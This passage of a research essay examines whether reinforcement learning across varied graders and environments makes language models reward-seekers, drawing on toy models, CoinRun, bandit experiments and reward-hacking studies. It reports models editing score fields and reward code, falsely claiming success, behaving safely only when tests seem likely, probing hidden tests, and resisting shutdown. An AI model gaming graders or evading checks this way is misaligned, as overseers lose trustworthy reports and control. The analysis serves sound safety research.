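The remaining differences probably include many of the graders' flaws. Developers can describe the differences they intended, but not flaws they don't know about, such as a judge's tendency to favor confident prose. The o3 checkpoint that returned an even number to a user who wanted an odd one shows how far a grader's criteria can diverge from the instructions. In another transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model added an unrelated piece of text-processing code because a grading script hidden in its workspace checked for it. If a training environment rewarded this, a model that only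 followed the user's instructions would earn less reward than one that read the script.

Developers can therefore use very different graders without rewarding a model for paying attention to them, as long as the task instructions explain what each grader scores. But clear instructions don't penalize a reward-seeker, which can get the same score as any other model that follows them.

### Collecting the gain with a table of habits

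Even where the extra gain is large, a policy can earn it without seeking reward. Suppose A's projects always contain a style checker's settings file, and B's always contain a test coverage report. A policy could learn to write short code when it sees the settings file and thorough code when it sees the report. It would then earn the full 1.0 without having any representation of a grader.

An example from Everitt and colleagues has the same structure. A university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this invented population, race affects which school a student attends, and the quality of the school affects later grades. The model never observes race, yet every optimal predictor responds to it through the school, so race has a response incentive. Gender has none because it affects neither the school nor the grades. The predictor needs no concept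 of race to respond to it. Likewise, a policy's code can change with the grader because a file changes with the grader, even if the policy has no concept of a grader.

The topic of a task can also be the cue to which grader will score it. If grader A scores every web task and grader B scores every database task, a policy can learn that web code should be short and database code thorough. These ordinary task heuristics earn all the extra reward that knowing the grader would. This is probably common, since each training environment comes with its own grader. A policy can therefore rely on such heuristics more easily when graders vary across environments that look different than when they vary across similar tasks.

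Whether such a table counts as pursuing reward depends on the definition. Turner says in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent can be a reward optimizer without explicitly representing reward or searching for ways to get it, so a large enough table of habits could be one. It would still not be reward-seeking, because no belief about the grader guides its actions.

In the Anthropic experiment, suppressing a model's representation of the grader lowered its training reward. This is evidence against a pure table of habits, since a policy that never used such a representation should lose nothing. But the drop in reward doesn't directly measure how much a policy gains from knowing the grader. In the illustration, a policy that suddenly lost this knowledge might write short code everywhere and earn 0.60, a drop of 0.40. If it had trained without the knowledge, it would have settled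 on thorough code and earned 0.65, so the gain is 0.35. Training two policies from the same starting point, one with the cues and one without, and comparing their final rewards would give a better estimate.

### Graders the policy has not met

The same training rewards can fit both a model that seeks reward and one that only follows a set of learned habits. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne used a similar ambiguity in a 2022 argument about advanced reinforcement learning agents. Cohen and Hutter explained that argument for general readers in The Conversation, in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*.

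Cohen and Hutter imagine a box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads this number and gives it to an agent as its reward. Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded, so the agent can't tell from experience which one determines its reward. To find out, it could put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward would then be the number on the paper. From then on, they argue, a rational agent would try to maximize the number the camera records, whatever happened to the world.

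The first half of the argument applies well to language models, because their rewards also leave the source of reward ambiguous while the grader is accurate. The second half assumes an agent that forms hypotheses about that source, has no strong prior belief about which one is true, and can test them at little risk. A policy trained by policy gradient may meet none of these conditions.

Developers can test whether a policy seeks reward or follows learned habits by introducing an unfamiliar grader, much like the reversed bonus for list comprehensions. For example, they could add a grader C that rewards detailed comments and describe it in a note in the project files. Before any training on C's scores, a reward-seeking policy would read the note and add comments, while a policy that had learned a separate habit for each grader would have none for C and would write short or thorough code as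 before.

The policy might also have a general habit of obeying notes about style, whoever wrote them. To check this, the developers could tell the policy that C no longer scores the project and see whether it still writes comments. The contrastive method avoids this problem because the task contains no note to obey.

Past behavior is also a limited guide to what a policy will do in a setting as new as this one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive theoretical bounds on an agent's behavior in new environments, given only its past behavior. These bounds limit prediction even if one assumes that an internal model of the world guides the agent.

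Perhaps a policy that succeeds under enough different conditions must at least have learned how those conditions produce reward. The closest formal result is in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, where Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Regret is how far an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. For small regrets, the model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and an optimal agent's model is exact. The theorems cover almost all decision tasks of the type they study, and the only exceptions are finely tuned cases.

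Their proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. In the two-grader illustration, suppose an observer knows the rewards but not how often A normally appears, and the policy can't see which grader it will get. The observer forces A to appear in a growing share of cases, tells the policy what that share is, and leaves the rest to chance. An optimal policy switches from thorough to short code once A's total share passes 8/15, or about 53%. If the switch comes when the observer is forcing A in one third of cases, the observer can infer that A normally appears 30% of the time, because 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.30) = 8/15.

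A policy trained with many graders doesn't necessarily represent them. Richens and Everitt show that a robust policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone who knew its choices under all these changes could work out the model. This doesn't imply that the network contains a separate model and uses it, because a large enough table of the right choices would contain the same information.

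The main theorems require the agent to perform well under changes to every relevant variable in the environment. They also cover only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't alter the parts of the environment that affect its reward, which excludes a coding agent that edits files as it works. Richens and Everitt expect they can relax the second condition.

A more serious obstacle is that the theorems assume a fixed utility function, which is the rule that turns outcomes into reward, and a new grader is a new rule. The theorems can still cover A and B if a single rule includes the grader's identity as a variable, as in the illustration. But C rewards something that this rule doesn't include, so a guarantee about A and B doesn't extend to how the policy will treat C.

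Related work studies agents that can pursue many different goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), from Dovetail Research, builds on a proof that an observer can estimate how an environment works from the actions a capable agent takes toward various goals. The paper extends the result to less general agents and to agents that act partly at random, though the estimates are worse for the random ones. In these proofs the observer gives the agent each goal, whereas a reward-seeking model has to work out what will score well from whatever signs of the grader it can find.

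## How training on many environments could favor reward-seeking

A policy that relies on habits needs new ones for each kind of task, while a reward-seeking policy can take the same approach everywhere by working out what its grader rewards. More diverse training might therefore make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 forum post by a researcher who worked on an earlier study of anti-scheming training, turns this hypothesis into a small mathematical model. It starts from the behavioral selection model, in which training strengthens whatever patterns lead to reward, and describes how fast competing patterns grow.

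### A race within one environment

Suppose that every attempt in an environment is either reward-seeking or not. Let p be the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking, s the average reward of those attempts, and h the average reward of all the others. The expected reward is then

J = p·s + (1 − p)·h.

The post calls s the reward-seeking skill. It calls h the local skill because it assumes that habits learned in one environment may be of little use in another. The difference s − h is the skill gap. If the gap is positive, thinking about the grader currently earns more reward than not thinking about it.

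Training changes all three quantities. The toy model keeps each of them between 0 and 1 by making it a sigmoid, or S-shaped function, of a hidden variable that can take any value:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), s = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), h = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

The variable z is the log-odds of reward-seeking. Both skills can approach 1, so a policy can in principle do the task perfectly whether or not it reasons about the grader.

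Gradient ascent moves each hidden variable in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise J. Differentiating J gives these rates:

rate of z = a_z · p(1 − p)(s − h)

rate of u = a_s · p · s(1 − s)

rate of v = a_h · (1 − p) · h(1 − h)

The constants a_z, a_s and a_h, which the post calls learnabilities, set how quickly each quantity responds to training. In the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common only while it earns more than the alternative. In the other two equations, the factors p and 1 − p mean that a policy gets better at an approach only by practicing it.

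Suppose a policy rarely seeks reward but initially does better when it does, with p = 0.01, s = 0.7 and h = 0.4, and all the learnabilities are 1. The log-odds of reward-seeking rise at 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.003 per unit of training time. The hidden variable for the local skill rises at 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.24. The local skill catches up because the policy practices it 99 times as often, and by then the share of reward-seeking attempts has grown only from 1% to about 1.01%. After that, the local skill succeeds more often than reward-seeking, and the share slowly falls.

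Reward-seeking can still take over in a single environment if the gap is large and the local skill improves slowly. It can also take over without any initial gap if the reward-seeking skill improves fast enough. One commenter suggested that this skill might improve that fast, because thinking explicitly about reward could lead a model to try more effective strategies, but also thought it quite plausible that narrower drives would make the best strategies easier to find.

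The heuristic wins in the worked example only because it can improve. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) gives each strategy a fixed reward instead. In one case, an honest strategy that can solve 80% of the tasks competes with a hack that always works. If the hack starts out rare, the policy learns the honest strategy first, but enough further training always leads it to the hack. In *Physics of RL*, practice can remove the rarer strategy's advantage before the policy shifts to it.

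### From one environment to a hundred

With many environments, each has its own p, s and h, and an update in one can also change the others. The toy model calls this transfer. If C_ij is the fraction of an update in environment j that carries over to environment i, then

rate of z_i = a_z · Σ_j C_ij · p_j(1 − p_j)(s_j − h_j),

with C_ii = 1. The two skills follow similar equations with their own transfer coefficients.

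If all N environments start out alike and the coefficient between any two is c, the sum multiplies the single-environment rate by 1 + (N − 1)c. With 100 environments and c = 0.5, the multiplier is 50.5, so the log-odds of reward-seeking rise at a rate of about 0.15 instead of 0.003. If local skills don't transfer, their rate stays at 0.24.

Since 0.15 is less than 0.24, the starting rates alone don't show which approach will prevail. Running the equations forward shows that the outcome depends on whether the reward-seeking skill transfers along with the tendency to think about graders. If getting better at working out what one grader rewards helps equally with the others (c = 0.5 again), the reward-seeking skill stays ahead of the local skill and reward-seeking eventually takes over. If only the tendency transfers, the share of reward-seeking attempts peaks at about 1.6% and then falls. Under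 that weaker assumption, reward-seeking would need between 200 and 300 environments to take over.

Local skills may transfer too. If all three quantities transfer equally well, the same multiplier applies to every rate, so adding environments speeds up the process without changing its outcome. The prediction therefore depends on a difference in transfer, not just on having more environments.

Two recent experiments suggest how much transfer to expect, although neither involves reasoning about graders. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models could stay with a rule or switch to an alternative called the hammer. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. How often a model tried the hammer at a particular decision during training barely predicted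 whether that decision improved. Whether switching increased sharply across the whole run was a much better predictor. The toy model assumes that reward-seeking spreads in a similar way.

*Witness* (2026), which trains models on interactive puzzle games, shows that ordinary skills can also transfer. On one game, the average number of levels completed rose from 1.19 to 6.44 after ten steps of reinforcement learning. Across the games tested, gains like this carried over to boards the model had never trained on, as long as the rules were the same. A hundred boards of one game should therefore count as roughly one environment in the toy model.

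### Critical diversity

*Physics of RL* defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. It calculates this for a case where reward-seeking starts with a higher skill and transfers well, while local skills barely transfer. In this case, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

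When p is small and N is large, the rate for z is approximately N·c·p·(s − h). If p is ten times smaller, it takes ten times as many environments to give reward-seeking the same initial rate. This relationship between N and p is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

Real environments don't all start alike, so the post also simulates environments with randomly drawn learnabilities and starting values. Each environment has a position in an abstract space, and environments that are closer together share more of what the policy learns. The simulation trains on 1 to 10,000 environments in three arrangements: a bell-shaped cloud of points in 4 dimensions, a cloud in 4 dimensions with more outliers, and a bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions.

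All three arrangements gave roughly the same pattern as the simple case, with similar slopes. The result assumes that reward-seeking has a higher skill on average than local skills and transfers at least as well. The author also rescaled the distances in each arrangement to bring critical diversity into a convenient range, so the slopes are meaningful, but we can't use the graphs to estimate how many environments would make a company likely to train a reward-seeker.

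The equations also leave out chance. In them, z rises slightly even if p is one in a billion, whereas a model in real training learns only from the attempts it samples. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, models that had seen the switch in 1 of every 23 decisions in their original training data usually learned to use it. They did so in nine of ten runs with small groups of attempts, closing 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When the switch was rarer in the data, reinforcement learning strengthened what the models already tended to do and left them worse off than no reinforcement learning.

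Similarly, in Geodesic's simulations with small batches, some runs happened to sample the hack early and then learned it, even though the equations predicted that runs from that starting point would end with the honest strategy. For a rare tendency like reward-seeking, two training runs with identical environments could therefore end differently.

### Three things that can vary

"More diverse environments" can mean at least three things, and they needn't have the same effect.

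| What varies | Example | Likely effect in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Web pages, database queries and data analysis, all scored by hidden tests | Local skills transfer less, which favors reward-seeking |
| What graders prefer | One judge likes short code and another likes thorough code | The skill gap grows if the policy can tell which judge it faces |
| How grading works | Unit tests in one environment, a model judge in another, a human rater in a third | The reward-seeking skill transfers less, which favors heuristics |

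The toy model has no variable for a grader. It represents an environment only by its starting values, its learnabilities and its transfer to other environments. The closest real equivalent to raising N while local skills don't transfer is a greater variety of tasks. The equations don't require the graders to differ, so the same result would follow if one test program scored every task.

Graders' preferences matter indirectly, because knowing them can help a model score higher, and that gain is one source of the skill gap. Where clear instructions remove the gain, there may be no advantage to carry over to other environments. Differences in how grading works should matter mostly by affecting how well skills transfer. For example, learning to find expected outputs in a test file helps little when a human rates the work.

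A company that adds environments usually increases all three kinds of variety together. Under its assumptions, the toy model supports the claim that task variety favors reward-seeking, but not the general claim that grader variety does.

### Do varied graders leave anything constant to aim at?

Varied grading might even prevent reward-seeking, because a policy would have no single grading mechanism to target. Editing test files works only in environments that have them, and flattering a model judge does not help a program compile. If each environment rewards a different trick, a policy might learn many narrow tricks, or it might learn to do the task if that is the only approach that works nearly everywhere.

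Schoen agreed with the claim that the grader can't be identified with any actual human who claps or frowns, and added that there isn't always a single conceptual grader. But he said enough environments do have one for models to reason about, and search for, a literal "grader". Models also think about types of task and the graders likely to come with them, so they don't seem to distinguish strictly between environments they recognize as graded and other environments.

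Højmark and colleagues go further, arguing that tracking the grader is a reliable way to get high reward under almost any reward function. They expect reinforcement learning to produce more of this behavior as companies scale up training. The grader may be a test, a judge or a rater, but something always assigns a score. They also think a capable model would naturally form a concept of the grader, much as it would of its user or developer.

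Their o3 results give this reply some support, because the later checkpoints followed grader preferences learned only from invented documents. But those documents always described an automated code grader, so the results don't show that the tendency would carry over to a very different grading process.

In the toy model, every environment is graded, which is a good reason to expect the tendency to think about graders to transfer between environments. The opposing argument is that the skill of satisfying graders may not transfer. This mattered in the worked example with 100 environments, where transferring the tendency alone was not enough to favor reward-seeking. For capable language models, the skill probably does transfer reasonably well when graders are visible, since reading a test script and reading a judge's instructions both depend on general comprehension. The case for transfer is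 weaker when graders are hidden, because the policy has to guess what they reward and may have nothing better to go on than the task itself.

### Objections to the model

Skills other than reward-seeking can also transfer across environments. One commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably generalizes very well without being reward-seeking, and another replied that the same is true of most of the abstract reasoning skills developers hope for. The toy model separates reward-seeking from everything else, which it treats as a single local skill, but following instructions carefully is also a general approach. If careful instruction-following transfers as well as thinking about the grader does, task variety should favor both equally, and the outcome would depend on the skill gap between them.

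Redwood Research's work on other fitness-seekers raises a similar difficulty. For example, a policy might seek a high return for its current action rather than for the whole episode. It would typically behave like a reward-seeker and be just as useful, so variety gives no obvious reason to expect reward-seeking in particular.

The equations also include no penalty for reasoning. The commenter who raised this thought a penalty could favor either reward-seeking or local skills. Learning one general skill may be easier than learning a separate skill for every environment, which favors reward-seeking. But if thinking about the grader adds little to the local skill, the policy would gain more from continued improvement in that skill.

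A simple way to model a penalty on reward-seeking, such as one for long reasoning, is to subtract a fixed positive amount k from the reward of each reward-seeking attempt. The skill gap becomes s − k − h. Once both skills are nearly perfect, the gap is negative, so training starts to favor the heuristic even if reward-seeking was ahead earlier. A policy that almost always seeks reward might never reach that point, because it would hardly practice the heuristic. The post limits its claim that reward-seeking is always favored to sufficiently intelligent models that can infer their reward function, and it sets such penalties aside.

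Another unrealistic assumption is that the two skills develop separately. A model that reasons about what the tests check still has to write the program, so it should benefit from what it learned about programming on other attempts. The author suggests a variant in which the reward-seeking skill improves as the local skill does, but not the other way around. Reward-seeking would then spread more easily, because the heuristic would catch up more slowly. The commenter's worry about overhead also assumes that reward-seeking depends on the local skill, but reaches the opposite conclusion. The author and the commenter disagree about whether thinking about the grader still helps once the policy is good at the task.

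Another exchange concerned what counts as reward-seeking. A commenter imagined an agent whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The agent might seize control of its own reward signal, force the user to exercise forever, or suggest helpful exercise routines as intended. The author replied that the toy model isn't meant to separate good outcomes from bad ones. In the author's view, an agent is a reward-seeker if it thinks about the grading process and aims at it, and such an agent could easily suggest helpful routines.

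The commenter replied that this combines two separate distinctions: whether the agent plans ahead and whether it treats the reward process as part of the world that it can change.

| | The reward process is something to change | The reward process is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans ahead** | Plans to take over its reward signal | Plans to force the user to exercise |
| **Doesn't plan ahead** | Happens to tamper with the signal, and reward strengthens the habit | Happens to put pressure on the user, and reward strengthens the habit |

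A coding model that reads the tests and writes a program to suit them belongs in the upper right, because it reasons about its grader without trying to alter it. A model whose reasoning leads it to edit the tests belongs in the upper left. Højmark and colleagues would call both reward-seeking, and the toy model would count both in the same p. But the two behaviors may transfer very differently, since reading a grader's criteria is useful in many environments where the policy can't change the grader. We therefore can't tell how much tampering to expect from a prediction that p will rise with task variety.

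The post describes several of the toy model's other assumptions as strong and unrealistic, including that transfer from different environments simply adds up and that a single number can represent reward-seeking. According to the post, the model's value is in identifying quantities that researchers could measure.

### The tests it needs, and the nearest ones so far

The author thinks testing the assumptions on existing large training runs is hopeless because too many things change at once, and proposes building small models to test them instead. Researchers would first choose or adjust environments so that thinking about the grader raises a model's score. They would then finetune the model so that it starts out thinking about the grader more often, because a small experiment might otherwise never sample enough of this thinking.

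The next step is to train on each environment separately, to see whether reward-seeking follows roughly the predicted S-shaped curve and whether it spreads faster when the skill gap is larger. Testing each trained model on the other environments would measure transfer, including whether reasoning about reward transfers better than local heuristics. Finally, the researchers would train on groups of environments. If the toy model is right, larger groups should need less of the initial finetuning before reward-seeking takes over.

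Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment so far, though they did not design it to test this model. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, they finetuned a small version of Google's Gemma 3 to answer multiple-choice questions under two names. As Alice, it answered correctly when the question was labeled A and refused when it was labeled B. As Bob, it did the reverse. After finetuning, it used each name about half the time.

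The researchers then applied reinforcement learning only to questions labeled A and rewarded only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Although the questions under the two labels were identical, its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B. The same basic pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

This supports the first step of the toy model, since training made the higher-scoring strategy more common even though the name wasn't part of the reward. It is much weaker evidence about variety. In a version with six labels, a model trained on three of them refused questions with the other three, but Barzdukas and colleagues had planted strategies that would fail this way, and they weren't comparing narrow training with broad training. Also, neither Alice nor Bob reasons about a grader.

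Geodesic also lists training on several tasks as future work, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether reward-seeking increases with the number of training environments. Such an experiment would need to hold the total number of attempts fixed, so that the effect of extra practice isn't mistaken for an effect of variety. It would also need some runs that add new tasks under one grader and others that add new graders for the same tasks, because the toy model gives different reasons to expect an effect from each.

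## Experiments that vary what is rewarded

Some of the clearest evidence on varied rewards comes from video games and slot-machine problems, where researchers trained small networks with no prior concept of a grader and could change one thing at a time. Later experiments with language models are closer to the training companies do, but their results are harder to interpret.

### The coin at the end of the level

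CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels with the coin always at the right end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

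This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Varying the layouts and enemies across training levels didn't prevent it, because going right and going to the coin earned the same reward in all of them.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it, and more randomization helped further. A policy that always ran to the right would have lost the reward in fewer than 2% of levels, because it would have hit some of the randomly placed coins by accident. Even a small average loss can apparently change what a policy learns, at least when training is long and a better rule is easy to find.

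*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) includes a replication with a different training algorithm and ten runs. Spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to produce agents that went for coins anywhere. A small spread was not enough in a maze experiment, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. As the region grew, the agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere but kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that heading for the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese.

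Training in CoinRun also produced a second network, the critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest near the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, moving away from the place with the highest estimated reward. The policy had learned to go right and was not following the critic's estimates.

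The researchers varied only the coin's position, which the agents could see on the screen. Coins always earned reward. The agents also had no memory and never received their reward as an input, so they could not have discovered a new rule. An agent that learned to chase coins wherever they appeared would resemble Carlsmith's training saint. If the researchers had started rewarding gems, it would have kept chasing coins until further training changed its weights.

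### Changing which action pays

A policy can learn to look for whatever is rewarded if the reward rule changes between tasks and the policy can observe its past rewards. Researchers call this kind of training meta-reinforcement learning. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describe versions of it.

In each round of training, a network with a memory acts for a fixed period in a randomly drawn task. At each step it receives its last action, the reward that followed, and anything it can observe about the task. Its memory resets before the next task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase total reward over the whole period. The weights change slowly over thousands of tasks, while the memory changes within each one, so after training the network can adapt to a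 new task with its weights fixed.

Duan and colleagues explain that this should happen because the agent has to act on its belief about which task it is in, as long as different tasks call for different strategies. The same condition makes it valuable to know which grader is in use.

The simplest example is the bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines. The policy repeatedly chooses among k arms. Arm i pays 1 with probability p_i and otherwise pays nothing, and each task draws new probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1. A policy that ignores past payoffs averages 0.5 per pull, whichever arms it chooses. A policy that somehow knew the best arm from the start would average

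E[max(p_1, …, p_k)] = k/(k + 1).

With ten arms, the best arm's average reward is about 0.91, so knowing which arm is best can add up to 0.41 per pull. The trained networks achieved most of that gain. The table compares their average total reward with that of the Gittins index, a method designed for bandit problems.

| Task | Random choice | Trained network | Gittins index | Best arm known from the start |
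|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 78.7 | 78.3 | 83.3 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 83.5 | 82.8 | 90.9 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 438.9 | 463.7 | 490.2 |

The network fell behind the Gittins method on the hardest problem. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy that method's choices, it matched the method's results, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning, not from what the network could represent.

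Wang and colleagues trained their networks on 20,000 two-armed bandits, froze the weights, and tested the networks on 300 new bandits. The best networks did better than two standard bandit algorithms but worse than the Gittins index. When the researchers removed only the reward from the network's inputs, performance dropped to chance on all the bandit tasks. The rewards varied as much as before, but the policy no longer had any information about which arm was better, and without it no strategy can average more than 0.5 per pull. This directly shows that varied rewards produce adaptive behavior only if the policy receives some information about them.

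Whether these networks seek reward depends partly on the definition. They store information about which arms give reward and act differently when the rewards differ, which a fixed habit of pulling the left arm wouldn't produce. But a policy with a general habit of repeating whatever earned high reward would look the same as one that represented a grader and its preferences. A bandit problem has no grader separate from the task, because the task is to find the arm that gives reward. The experiments therefore show that reinforcement learning can produce flexible pursuit of a reward signal, but not whether a policy would pursue that signal at the expense of the task, since the two never conflict.

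How a network adapts also depends on the tasks it trained on. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of arms whose reward probabilities always add up to 1, so pulling one arm also gives information about the other. Standard bandit algorithms aren't built to exploit this, but a network can learn to. The researchers found that the learned procedures carry over only partly to related kinds of bandit. By analogy, a language model trained with test suites might become good at working out what test suites reward but remain poor at working out what human raters reward.

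### Language models that can see earlier results

Language models usually don't see their score during an attempt, though a coding agent that runs tests sees something close to it. In some recent experiments, the model's prompt includes past results.

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen 2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on five-armed bandits. Before each of 50 pulls, the prompt listed how many times the model had tried each arm and the arm's average reward so far. The trained models did about as well as standard bandit algorithms. They also handled problems six times as long as those in training, and rewards drawn from a different family of probability distributions. But they were greedier than the original models, and sometimes gave up on an arm too soon after a few poor results.

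The researchers also varied the training score, while the prompt always reported the real payoffs. In one version, the model scored 1 if it picked the arm that a standard algorithm would have picked and 0 if it didn't, regardless of the arm's payoff. Models trained with this score did best, and often collected larger payoffs than the algorithm they had learned to match. They made good use of the payoffs in the prompt, even though those weren't their training reward. Behavior that tracks a visible score is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the process that trains it.

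Other researchers let a model try the same task several times with its earlier attempts in view. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, give an action credit for what happens in later attempts as well as its own:

G = g_n + γ·g_{n+1} + γ²·g_{n+2} + …

Here g_n is the return from that action to the end of attempt n, and the other terms are the returns from later attempts. With γ set to 0.6, as in the main experiments, an action in a failed first attempt can have a return of up to 0.6 if the second attempt earns 1. The model therefore benefits from using an early attempt to learn how the task works. With up to three attempts, this training beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on a box-pushing puzzle, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping task.

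In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ability to learn in context carries over to unfamiliar games. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, with three attempts at each puzzle. They trained a comparison model on the same games but rewarded it for single attempts. Neither model trained on the two test games. The table shows how often each model succeeded on its third attempt.

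| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22% | 27% |
| Single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| Three attempts with a record of earlier ones | 55% | 59% |

Lin and colleagues used varied games but scored them all the same way, deliberately ignoring each game's own points and giving 1 for completing a puzzle and 0 otherwise. The model seems to have learned a general skill of using its failures that doesn't require any idea of a grader. This supports one of the objections to *Physics of RL*, that reward-seeking is far from the only ability that can spread across varied tasks.

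The same skill could still help a model learn about its grader. If a coding environment returned a score after each submission, this kind of training would reward a model for using its first submission to find out what the hidden tests check. GPT-5.6 Sol similarly probed METR's secret tests, though nobody has shown that training over several attempts caused this.

### Four environments with loopholes

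In all of these bandits and puzzles, getting the reward means doing the task. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) deliberately separates the two by training language models with reinforcement learning in four environments, each with a different loophole. The models were never told to exploit the loopholes. IBM Research describes the setups in *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*.

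| Environment | What the models learned to do | A simple habit that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests come in different writing styles | Act safely only in situations that look like tests | Refuse requests written in a certain style |
| The model answers questions and reports whether it was right, with infrequent audits | Claim to be right regardless | Always report success |
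| An automatic metric scores summaries by how many word sequences they share with a reference | Copy text that raises the metric | Reuse phrases from the source |
| The model submits code in a structured file that includes an editable score | Change the score | Write a high number in that field |

The models often learned these exploits, and in some cases their ordinary task performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only that performance would have seen nothing wrong. Copying text earned reward from the beginning, but according to IBM Research, the models discovered the exploits in the first two environments by chance, and reward then made them more common.

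The environments differed in what the policy could see. In the first, writing style was a visible cue to which behavior would be rewarded, so a model could gain by responding to it. The second and third exploits need no cue, because the same behavior works every time. In the last environment, the score itself was visible. A habit could account for any of the four exploits, including the edited score (see the right-hand column), so none of them is good evidence of reward-seeking by itself.

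The transfer tests are more informative. The researchers checked whether a model that had learned one exploit would use another without further training, and whether it would discover another more quickly. IBM Research describes the exploits as behaving like general skills, but the researchers more cautiously describe the transfer in the paper's abstract as "structured but limited". One would expect limited transfer from a set of partly related habits. If the models had learned to look for whatever their grader rewards, they should have exploited loopholes more widely, at least in environments where the loophole is easy to see.

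The exploits also spread by distillation. The researchers finetuned student models on the outputs of teacher models that had learned to exploit a loophole. The students picked up the exploits even though this step gave them no reward for using them. A model can therefore learn an exploit by imitation, without discovering that it is rewarded. In several cases, exploits were harder to remove from models that had learned them through reinforcement learning than from models that had learned them by imitation. However, if a teacher's outputs include reasoning about how to satisfy the grader, the student could learn that reasoning too.

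### Hacks that carry over to new tasks

Earlier studies found exploits spreading between tasks that look less alike. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of increasingly serious loopholes, from flattering users about their political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the models access to the code that computed their reward, which the models hadn't been able to change in training. The models rewrote that code in well under 1% of attempts, while a model not trained on the loopholes never did.

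The kind of loophole changed from stage to stage, and the reward code was visible in the final test. Flattering a user and editing a program have almost no steps in common, so repeating an earlier action can't explain the whole progression. A broader willingness to raise the score by any available means explains it better. But altering a checklist is already quite similar to altering reward code. The low rate also means that either the tendency was weak or very few situations brought it out.

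Kei Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues reported a related result the same year in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*. Models trained on some exploitable tasks became more likely to exploit different flaws in tasks they had not trained on. The models could have been reasoning about graders, but they might also have learned something vaguer, such as that a poor answer is acceptable when it scores well.

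*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that a model can learn to take the grader into account. The researchers finetuned models on about a thousand conversations about harmless tasks, such as writing poems or simple functions. In each conversation, the user explained how they would judge the answer, and the assistant exploited that method. Afterwards, the models exploited scoring methods in new settings and tended to prefer less knowledgeable graders when given a choice. That preference requires at least some idea of what makes a grader easy to satisfy, and a habit of filling answers with keywords wouldn't produce it.

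These models learned by imitating examples and never received a reward for exploiting anything. Each example also stated the grading method. The study shows that a small amount of text can teach a model to aim at graders, but not that reinforcement learning with varied graders will do so. One of the models, GPT-4.1, also showed unrelated misbehavior such as resisting shutdown. Anthropic later found similar side effects in models that learned to hack its production coding environments.

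Most of these language-model experiments change the task and the loophole together, so they can't isolate the effect of having more graders. Chen and colleagues came closer by training models on the same bandits under different scoring rules, but each model trained under only one rule, and the study measured how well the models explored, not whether they followed a grader. Unlike these studies, the coin experiment increases variety in steps and shows how much is enough. An equivalent experiment for graders would keep the same coding problems and let a second grader score 2% of attempts, then 10%, then half. The contrastive test with opposite beliefs could then show whether the models had become more responsive to what a grader rewards.

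## What the model can see or guess about its grader

When a second grader scores some of the attempts, a model can learn to look for that grader only if something reveals its presence. Developers can remove some sources of information about a model's grader much more easily than others.

| Channel | Example | How developers could close it |
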